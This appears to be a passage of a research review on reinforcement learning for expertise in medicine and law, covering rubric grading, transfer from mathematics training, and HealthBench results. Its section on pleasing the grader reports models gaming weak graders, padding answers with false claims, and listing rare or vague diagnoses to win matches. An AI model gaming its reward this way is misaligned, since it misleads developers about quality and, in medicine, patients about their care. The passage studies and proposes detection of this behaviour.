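One reply to the worry about judgment is that courts keep reducing the need for it. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a court has held that a moped counts as one because its speed endangers pedestrians. A later court then has to reach the same result for a fast motorized scooter. Each decision settles more cases, so a program could check more of them.

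But someone has to decide whether the scooter resembles the moped in the ways that matter, and their checker can't yet handle that kind of reasoning by analogy. One of their own examples also shows that precedents don't always settle a question. A US appeals court thought an earlier ruling had settled that a dredge, a floating digging machine, was not a "vessel." The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the dredge was a vessel.

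### Rewarding the steps of a diagnosis

A doctor's work includes deciding what to ask and when to stop asking, and a reward for the final answer says little about either. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this with simulated patients. The model starts with an incomplete case. At each turn, it either asks about one finding or commits to an action, such as emergency treatment. Its score is

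value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions

The researchers designed the simulator, so a program can calculate the ideal sequence of questions for every case. This makes the final outcome perfectly checkable.

They trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on this score alone. Its average score in the diagnosis task rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but the average number of questions it asked fell from 2.5 to 1.8, further from the ideal of about 3.9. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the ideal procedure is to ask four questions and then start emergency treatment. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient.

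In a second version, the model also earned credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The average test score, which didn't include this credit, still rose to 0.313. For patients of moderate severity, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the ideal score in 67% of cases, compared with 38% with outcome rewards alone. The difference in average score was small, and the results of the three training runs for each method overlapped. The test included only two high-risk patients, so it can't show whether the method makes emergencies safer.

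The size of the credit strongly affects how many questions the model asks. In a task about dosing blood thinners, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units. At a credit of 0.1 per unit, such a question earned 0.033, just above the 0.03 penalty for asking it, and the model asked 2.67 questions on average, close to the ideal 2.77. At 0.03 per unit, a question earned only 0.01, and the model averaged 1.24 questions. At 0.2 per unit, it averaged 4.10.

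Even the best-calibrated rate didn't improve the overall score in the dosing task, and outcome rewards alone scored slightly higher overall in a medication-refill task. Rewards for intermediate steps did clearly better on only one of the three tasks. They also relied on a simulator that gives the exact informativeness of each question, which nobody knows for a real patient. More generally, the model didn't learn a sound procedure from a perfect check on the outcome, which counts against the idea that checkable answers are enough to produce expertise.

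### Learning to please the grader

The most serious objection to rubric training is that models learn to satisfy the grader instead of the expert whose judgment the rubric is supposed to capture. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias is the part that a model can exploit, as with the grader that passed any confident answer. A model might also exploit a bias toward unnecessary length, flattery of the user or bare claims that an answer meets all the requirements.

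In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, measured how much this happens. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical or science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, the grader from *Rubrics as Rewards*, or a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

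| Training grader | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker grader, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The grader often accepted answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or that were on the right topic but never made the required claim. The HealthBench score of the model trained with this grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving to the end.

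However, a better grader solved only part of the problem. When the three leading models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised scores for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered those for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

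Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are partly to blame. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or penalizing content that should not be there. An expert can list the facts that a good answer needs but can't list every way an answer might mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

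This is strong evidence against training on automatically written rubrics, but it doesn't show that rubrics written by experts would fail as badly. The doctors' rubrics in HealthBench put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, which is better but still lopsided. Adding negative criteria may not help by itself. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score didn't change. They suspect that models write poor negative criteria because writing good ones requires anticipating the mistakes a model will make.

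The result is also relevant to the legal training. Applied Compute warned that a capable model will exploit any flaw in a grader, and it tested its own grader, GPT-5 Mini, before training. GPT-5 Mini matched the shared verdicts of two stronger models on more than 97% of criteria. But GPT-4o-mini had also agreed with its panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, and that didn't prevent the later failures. Agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a grader will correctly judge answers a model has learned to write for it. GLM-5.1's gains are probably more reliable than most, since it's hard to fake a missing document or an exact figure.

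Models can also game the grading of medical diagnoses. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model to propose diagnoses from pathology reports. They found that models would add rare diseases to every case to increase the chance of a match, and would give diagnoses so vague that they fit many diseases. The researchers penalized both. To detect vagueness, the grader compared each diagnosis with a list of similar but wrong ones from the original case, and counted it as too vague if it matched most of them. Their 7-billion-parameter model then did better than much larger reasoning models at including the right disease in its first list.

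Other researchers have proposed more general remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It also has a stronger grader mark the same answers during training. A constant difference between the two graders' scores may only mean that one is more lenient, but a growing difference suggests that the model is gaming the weaker one.

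Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weaker grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time real quality peaked, even though the training reward was still rising, so a developer could stop training at that point.

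In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to keep training useful for longer by adding grading criteria as it proceeds. Their grader compares two answers on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, they add a new criterion and give it half the total weight, which reduces the reward for tricks that work on old criteria. Comparisons can also separate answers that would all get full marks on a fixed scale. On a fiction-writing test, the model trained this way won about 74% of comparisons with the original model, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won about 58%. The model trained with added criteria kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas DeepSeek-AI had worried about reward hacking after a few hundred.

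Human readers preferred the rubric-trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is the best evidence in these studies that rubric training can improve more than a grader's score. The same method raised results on HealthBench by 14.6%, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model could score higher by adding more of what rubrics reward. A convincing medical result would need doctors to compare the answers without a rubric.

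## Whether gains in mathematics and code carry over to medicine and law

Harvey trained its models on legal work to make them better at legal work. It could have saved much of that effort if a model could practice on mathematics, where grading is cheap, and become a better lawyer as a result. Researchers call this *transfer*, meaning improvement in one field caused by training in another. The explanations for uneven progress lead to different expectations about it:

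- If a single general ability underlies all the scores, RLVR on mathematics should raise medical and legal scores too.
- If models improve only at what developers reward, training on mathematics should leave medicine and law roughly where they were.
- If stored knowledge is the limit, practice at mathematics should help with medical questions that require reasoning and do little for those that require a missing fact.

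A lack of transfer would fit both the verifiability hypothesis and the investment account, so finding it wouldn't show which is right. Strong transfer would be a problem for both, because easily obtained practice in mathematics would then improve models' performance in law too, leaving a much smaller gap to explain.

### Eighteen models before and after training

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, took 18 open models that various developers had trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its version from before that training. The models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five that they call knowledge-intensive. The last group includes MedQA, PubMedQA (questions about medical research papers) and LegalBench (a large collection of short legal tasks).

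On average, models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code. They lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests, so at face value none of the improvement carried over.

But a few extreme models have a large effect on these averages. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME rose from 8.0% to 77.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its starting version already solved 81% of the school word problems in GSM8K, so it probably knew more mathematics than 8.0% suggests and failed to give answers in a form the grader could read. The median is less sensitive to such cases. Across the 14 models that had practiced only mathematics or code, the median changes were:

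| Benchmark | Median change (points) |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +2.1 |
| AIME 2024 | +2.2 |
| PubMedQA | +0.4 |
| LegalBench | +0.2 |
| MedQA | −0.6 |

The typical model still showed no gain in medicine or law, but it gained only about two points in mathematics, so if a tenth of that gain had carried over, it would have been too small to detect.

Answer format also distorts the scores on knowledge-intensive tests. After training on mathematics and code, the model Skywork-o1 fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, which asks whether statements about a table are true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. Its MedQA score fell from 26.6% to 2.5%, also far below guessing. Lost knowledge alone can't explain scores that low, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. Format can also create false gains. Another model scored 5.2% on MedQA before training, which is also below guessing,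 and 40.1% afterward.

(One alarming figure in the study is just a misprint. The text puts a finance model's PubMedQA score at 3.26% before training and 1.28% after it, but the full results give 0.326 and 0.128, or 32.6% and 12.8%.)

### Forty thousand problems per field

Because the 18 models had different developers, data and training methods, Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems, and everything else stayed the same. All three kinds of problem had checkable answers. When the researchers checked a sample of the rewards by hand, 94% were right in mathematics, 99% in code and 97% for the knowledge-intensive questions.

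| Training | AIME 2024 | MedQA | PubMedQA | LegalBench | FinBench (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 26.1 | 61.6 | 58.6 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 31.9 | 23.3 | 63.6 | 58.5 | 44.7 |
| Code | 29.6 | 22.2 | 66.2 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| Knowledge-intensive questions | 32.3 | 22.1 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 41.4 |

Mathematics practice did not improve the model's performance in medicine or law overall. Practice on knowledge-intensive questions made the model better at mathematics by a statistically significant amount, but worse in the field it had practiced.

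That model did learn from its practice questions. Its average reward rose by 71% during training, compared with 9.7% for the mathematics model, but the improvement didn't carry over to the tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the steps of mathematical reasoning along with much else, so practising it helps with mathematics, but practising mathematics doesn't help with it. A simpler possible explanation is that the practice questions came from many subjects and the tests from a few. The researchers had also removed questions that only asked for a fact, which are common in medical exams. Either way, the result counts against the idea that reliable checking is enough, because the knowledge-intensive rewards were about as reliable as the mathematical ones and medical, legal and financial scores still didn't improve.

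Still, this experiment could hardly have detected transfer to medicine or law. The starting model's 26.1% on MedQA is close to chance, so it had little medical ability for better reasoning to draw on. The LegalBench scores are suspiciously uniform. The researchers repeated the mathematics run with another training method, with different amounts of training, and with a different starting model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. All twelve models they report, ten trained and two untrained, scored between 58.0% and 59.1% on LegalBench. Two unrelated starting models are unlikely to be equally good at law by chance. The models may be giving some default answer, in which case their scores would stay the same whatever they learned.

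In the Llama run, practicing only mathematics also raised the model's score on the medical benchmark MedQA from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems don't teach which drug treats which disease, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge. It probably learned to reason before answering, or simply to state its answer clearly. This is a useful kind of transfer, but it isn't new medical expertise.

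The starting model also matters because reinforcement learning can add less when a model has already learned to imitate worked reasoning. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version without earlier reasoning training improved by nearly 40% on AIME 2024, while the one that had already imitated long worked solutions improved by only 5%. The small model in the three main runs had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, as had the starting versions of seven of the 18 models. A starting model with more room to improve would be better for testing whether gains in mathematics carry over.

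### Mathematics practice for a larger model

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used such a model. They took the base version of Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and trained one copy on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Other copies learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. The researchers then tested all of them in mathematics and elsewhere. The copy trained by reinforcement learning changed as follows:

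| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
| HeadQA (medicine and health) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |

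Reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly helped with science and programming, but it raised the score on HeadQA, a set of Spanish exam questions for specialist healthcare posts, by only 2.6 points. Imitation training taught the model a lot of mathematics but lowered its HeadQA score to about 35%. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics transfers well to other fields and that imitation often makes a model forget other skills.

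To express transfer as a single number, they define a transfer index. The relative gain on a benchmark is

(score after − score before) / score before

and the index is

100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 would mean that models improved as much in the other fields as in mathematics, and a negative index would mean that they got worse in those fields.

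From the scores in the table, the average relative gain is 176% in mathematics and 148% on the other four tests, which gives an index of about 84. (Huan and colleagues report 79.6. They also report an average score of 60.0 for the other four tests, though the entries average 51.0.) Almost all of this apparent transfer comes from ACPBench, where the model started so low that its relative gain was very large. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15, and for HeadQA alone it is about 4.

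The index can also be high for a model that has barely improved. One of the imitation copies got worse at programming and on HeadQA, yet its transfer index is 741.5 because the index divides its huge gain on ACPBench by its small gain in mathematics.

Even the ACPBench gain is doubtful. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model and measured 54.3% on ACPBench, so the original 10.7% probably reflects an answer-format problem. Changing only this figure in the formula to 54.3% gives an index of about 14.

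The way the later study scored HeadQA changes what the flat medical result means. The model didn't write anything. A program picked the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability. This measures what the model knows without working through the question, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly teaches a model to reason at length. Huan and colleagues may have used the same method, since their starting score of 37.6% is close to the later study's 36.1%. If so, the model had no chance to use what it had practiced, and the small gain is good evidence that mathematics practice adds few medical facts but hardly any evidence about clinical reasoning.

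The model gained 15.1 points on the science questions in GPQA, which are a better guide to reasoning because it could write out its working. The two results are what we would expect if training on mathematics helped the model use its knowledge but did not add to it. Similarly, practice on reasoning-heavy medical questions also improved BioMed-R1's answers to factual questions. But GPQA covers physics, chemistry and biology, and a hard physics question is much closer to mathematics than diagnosing a patient with five complaints is.

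### Why the same practice helps one model and hurts another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues reused the mathematics problems from the earlier experiment to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's GPQA score rose from 42.4% to 47.3%, but Gemma's fell from 38.1% to 35.9%. On HeadQA, Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5. Imitation did not always do worse than reinforcement learning, as the Qwen copy trained to imitate worked solutions reached 56.1% on GPQA.

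Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategy a model picks. They had Qwen answer 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming 16 times each, before and after training, and had another model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen divided its attempts among three methods before training and used one of them, binary search, every time afterward. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's attempts at the same question.

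They then used a simplified model of training to prove that, in the extreme case, this leaves the trained model with only the strategies that related practice problems supported most. Its preferences among those strategies stay the same.

In a made-up legal example, a model has to decide whether a courier is an employee. It works through a list of legal criteria 50% of the time, compares the courier with earlier cases 30% of the time and calculates hours and pay 20% of the time. Mathematics practice reinforces working through criteria and calculating, but not comparing cases. After training, the model works through the criteria 71% of the time (50/70), calculates 29% of the time and never compares cases. Its chance of success has risen from 50% to 71% if the criteria settle the question, but fallen from 30% to zero if the answer depends on a similar earlier case.

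A legal benchmark would contain both types of question, so the average could stay the same while a model improved on one type and got worse on the other. This is speculative for law, because none of the 240 questions was about law, but it fits the mixed results for Qwen and Gemma, which presumably started with different preferences.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more favorable results for training in mathematics. The study calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained in one of four areas, none of them medicine or law, and tested in the others. Training in mathematics helped most, raising the guaranteed minimum for general reasoning by 25.9 points. General reasoning was the easiest area to improve, since training in any of the other three helped.

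### Changing the reward but not the problems

All these experiments trained models on checkable answers, so they can't show whether checkability caused the gains. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) kept the problems the same and changed only the reward, using the base version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

One copy of the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers. A second copy trained on the same problems in the same order, but a reward model scored its responses without access to the correct answers. A third copy trained on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, and the reward model again scored its responses.

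| Practice | Source of the reward | MATH-500 | AIME (2024–2026) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training with the answer check added 8.2 points on MATH-500, and training with the reward model on the same problems added 7.2. Training on chat requests, most of which were unrelated to competition mathematics, added 7.6. The researchers sorted the mistakes on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors had become less common, so the gains didn't come from tidier formatting.

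This is close to the experiment needed to test version 3 of the hypothesis. Without the check, the model kept nearly 90% of its improvement on MATH-500 and more than 70% on AIME. If checkability itself caused the gains in mathematics, most of the improvement should have disappeared.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognize correct reasoning. People tend to prefer right answers, so a model that imitates their preferences will have learned something about correctness. The experiment therefore compares a perfect check with a fairly good one, rather than with no check. A reward model might be much worse at recognizing a sound treatment plan.

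The training was also very short. Each copy made about 61,000 graded attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Sixty rounds of practice are too few to test the best argument for checkable answers, which is that they stay reliable for longer. The study also limited each response to 3,072 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that helps with hard competition problems.

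Training with the answer check may keep an advantage on the hardest problems even in short runs. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 14.3% on AIME, compared with 11.7% for chat practice. In a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model, chat practice scored higher on AIME (15.7% to 13.5%), but the answer check scored higher on OlympiadBench (46.5% to 43.4%). These differences are only two or three points between single training runs, so they are weak evidence.

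The difference in conversation is far larger. The model that practiced chat with a reward model scored 61.2%, about twice the score of the model that practiced mathematics with an answer check. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave both models lower scores but ranked them in the same order. General-Reasoner had practiced on 46 times as many checkable questions as the mathematics model, including some from business, economics and history, but scored only 30.3%. An answer check scores only the final answer in a response.

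The study included no medical or legal tests, but a legal memo is more like an open-ended reply than a competition answer. If the result extends to memos, a model won't learn to write good ones by practicing on problems with answer keys, and developers will have to reward the qualities that make a memo good.

### Tests on legal work

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of transfer to law. They took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions and trained copies of it with different kinds of reinforcement learning, none of which focused on law. They then tested the copies on PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, where a language model graded the answers against rubrics.

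| Training | PLawBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0 |
| Mathematics with an answer check | 51.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for long answers | 54.0 |
| Chat requests with automatic checks of format | 52.6 |
| Chat requests with rubrics | 56.4 |
| Rewritten chat requests with rubrics | 62.8 |

Training on mathematics did not improve legal work. A model trained on mathematics without a length penalty did slightly worse at legal work, and on another test in the same study its reasoning ran so long that 66% of its answers were cut off. Training on ordinary requests with checkable rewards didn't improve legal work either. Training with rubrics did, especially when the researchers first rewrote vague requests so that there was something definite for a rubric to test.

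The researchers turned one user's question about what testosterone levels are safe for men into a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter's unusually high result. The criteria for a good answer then included ruling out natural causes, and 10 of the 13 criteria separated better answers from worse ones. When a model rewrote the question without first identifying the key points of a good answer, it cited a specific medical guideline, and every answer to that version failed all six criteria.

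The legal gains also varied by task. The copy trained on rewritten requests gained 12.6 points on open-ended drafting and 10.7 on giving advice, but only 3.2 on case analysis that required a lot of legal knowledge. As with HeadQA, training outside the field improved the way the model worked more than its knowledge of the field.

These results come from single training runs, and both the training and the test used rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric-trained models can win when answers are graded with a rubric and lose when they are graded without one. Zhang and colleagues used different models as graders for training and testing, which protects against flaws in one grader but not against a weakness that rubrics share. They don't report asking lawyers to compare the answers.

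Training on medical questions can apparently improve performance in law as well. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with rubrics that the researchers repaired when they found ways to exploit them. On the hard questions in PRBench, the model gained 5.6 points in law, 7.4 in finance and 6.6 overall. A model trained with unrepaired rubrics gained 1.2 points overall. Harvey Tenet was trained on legal work and barely improved on the same questions, though it started from a much stronger model with less room to improve.

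Training on one medical task doesn't always help a model with other medical questions. After Hua and colleagues trained a model on diagnosis, its score on the English version of MedQA slipped from 53.5% to 52.5%. They attribute the drop to narrow training, which used a single diagnostic task and a limited number of cases. But *MedCalc-R1* (2026) reports that training on medical calculations also helped with GSM8K and GPQA. Medical calculation is largely arithmetic, so it has a good deal in common with those tests.

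For programming, the best recent evidence comes from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six programming benchmarks they tested, including one with projects that take many hours. Before training, the model usually came close to solving a task. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. It would drop a requirement, break something that had worked before, or test only the cases it had already thought of, and it made these mistakes less often after training. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming.

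None of their tests covered law, but the description would fit much legal work. Gemini 4 Argon's results on Vals AI's legal test were also mostly near misses. Someone who learns to reread the client's instructions before finishing will do better in either profession. Mehta's group had earlier found such transfer in the other direction, when training a model on office work with no programming tasks raised its score on a programming test from 20.5% to 26.3%. None of these studies measured whether training on code reduces near misses in law.

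### Reconciling the results

The two studies differ less in their results for medicine and law than in their conclusions. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains mostly stay in the fields where the model was rewarded, and Huan and colleagues conclude that gains spread to other fields, but neither study found much improvement on a legal or medical test except in the Llama run. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

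| Study | Starting model | Change on AIME 2024 | Change in medicine | Change in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen, 1.5B, already trained to reason | +4.0 | −2.8 (MedQA) | −0.1 (LegalBench) |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama, 3B | +4.3 | +33.4 (MedQA) | −0.2 (LegalBench) |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, 12B | +2.5 | −0.5 (HeadQA) | – |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen, 14B | +18.8 | +0.9 (HeadQA) | – |
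| Huan and colleagues | Qwen, 14B | +42.7 | +2.6 (HeadQA) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen, 32B | not reported | – | 0.0 (PLawBench, with length penalty) |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies is about fields other than medicine and law. Huan and colleagues counted gains in science, programming and planning as evidence of transfer, while Hu and colleagues grouped medicine and law with finance and fact-checking. Huan and colleagues also began with a model that had far more room to improve, so there was a larger gain to carry over.

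The results make sense if practice can teach a model both to give its answer in a readable form and to develop habits such as reasoning before answering, choosing a suitable method and checking that nothing is missing. Learning the form would account for some of the largest jumps and collapses. The habits carry over when a new task needs them, as with mathematics and physics. But practice on mathematics doesn't teach medical or legal facts or reward the qualities that distinguish good advice from a correct number.

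On this reading, the strong version of the general-ability account is wrong, at least for models of this size, because a single ability that improved everything should have raised the PLawBench score along with mathematics. The verifiability hypothesis better predicts that law would lag, but Yin and colleagues' results suggest that its explanation is wrong. Their model improved at mathematics almost as much without an answer check, and both they and Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended work improved when developers rewarded it, even with an imperfect grader. In these short runs, what developers rewarded mattered more than whether a program could verify it.

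The evidence for clinical reasoning is weaker than the evidence for law. Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored HeadQA in a way that doesn't let the model reason, and the small models in the MedQA tests started out scoring about as well as guessing. A fair test would be to train a large base model on mathematics alone, let it write out its reasoning about realistic patients, and ask doctors to compare its answers with the base model's.

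## Whether medicine has lagged

The transfer experiments used much smaller models than the ones doctors and patients now consult. Version 1 of the verifiability hypothesis, that models have gained more expertise in fields with checkable answers, is mainly about the leading models, so their scores over time are a rough test of it.

Medicine could have lagged in two senses. Models might have improved less in medicine than in mathematics after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, or they might compare worse with doctors than with mathematicians. A field can lag in one sense and not the other, since models that started out strong could improve slowly and still outscore the professionals.

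Exam questions no longer help much with either. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, re-ran eight promising benchmarks and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the three best models each scored at least 85 out of 100 on them. Tests with open-ended answers provide more useful evidence.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Jason Wei, who proposed verifier's law, is a co-author of HealthBench. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades it using a rubric that physicians wrote for that particular reply.

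Harmful content costs points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the formula for a later version of the test:

score = points earned / total of the positive points

Suppose a man writes that he has chest pain. A reply earns 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, but loses 8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. A reply that asks when the pain began and then suggests waiting scores (5 − 8) / 15 = −0.2, where 15 is the maximum number of points. If the average over all conversations is negative, it is reported as 0.0.

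The table combines the HealthBench scores OpenAI published with GPT-5 and with its open models. The scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, come from the company's announcements of o1 and o3. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | HealthBench (%) | HealthBench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 74 | 41.8 | 7.9 |
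| o3-mini | 87 | 37.8 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 93 | 50.1 | 17.5 |
| o3 | 92 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 without extended thinking | – | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | – | 67.2 | 46.2 |

Scores in medicine also jumped, but later than in mathematics. From GPT-4o to o1, the first reasoning model, the AIME score rose by 62 points and the HealthBench score by about 10. The larger medical gain, 18 points, came with o3, roughly half a year after OpenAI first showed o1. By then AIME scores were too close to the maximum to rise much. These results come from one company's models on two very different tests, so the evidence for a delay is suggestive at best.

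The scores of small models offer some evidence about what was holding medicine back. o3-mini beat o1 by 13 points on AIME but trailed it on HealthBench, and o4-mini matched o3 in mathematics but was almost 10 points behind it in medicine. Stored knowledge could be the limit, since small models store fewer facts. But a few months later, a small version of GPT-5 scored 64.1% on HealthBench, only three points below the full model. The small model probably didn't store nearly as many medical facts as the large one, but it may have learned what a good reply to a health question contains.

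Longer thinking explains only part of the rise. GPT-5 without extended thinking scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and extended thinking added another 13. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, performs about as well as the company's slower thinking models on a combination of health tests. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed, since a company can train a fast model to imitate a reasoning model's answers.

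High average scores can also hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that HealthBench scores fall by about a third when researchers score a model on its worst replies, and that models still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

### Rubric training or general progress

The rise in HealthBench scores could come from training models with rewards based on physicians' rubrics, or from general improvement that included medicine. OpenAI credits both advances in its models and its work with physicians, but doesn't separate their effects. The physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and their feedback becomes grading criteria. Gunjal and colleagues showed that rubric rewards can raise a small model's HealthBench score, so the first explanation is possible.

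OpenAI's models aren't well ahead of competitors' models on health questions, as they should be if its physicians were the main cause. In 2026 OpenAI released a harder version of the test, on which its GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0%. The similar scores suggest that general progress was the main cause, but they aren't conclusive, because OpenAI published HealthBench's rubrics and other companies could have trained on similar ones.

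In an independent study, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the hospital system NYU Langone compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools built for clinicians. Their preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used 1,000 test items. The later version in *Nature Medicine* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

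The general models won on all three parts of the study. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores:

| Part | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 97.4% (Gemini) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Open-ended health conversations | 88.0% (GPT) | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The third part consisted of 100 questions from physicians, with answers graded for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

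General ability seems to have mattered more than medical content. If models mainly lacked medical content, products built around it should have had an advantage, and they didn't. The clinical tools may run on older or cheaper models, though, which would explain some of the difference. The study also compares only AI systems, so it can't show how any of them compares with a doctor.

### Comparing models with doctors

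Rebecca Soskin Hicks and other OpenAI researchers introduced HealthBench Professional, the harder version of the test, in April 2026. They selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and AI models. The requests cover consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would in a random sample, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

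Physicians also wrote replies to these cases, with unlimited time and web access. OpenAI ran all the tests in the table, and its *GPT-6 Astra* reports the September scores.

| Who wrote the replies | Reported (2026) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | April | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | April | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 48.1 |
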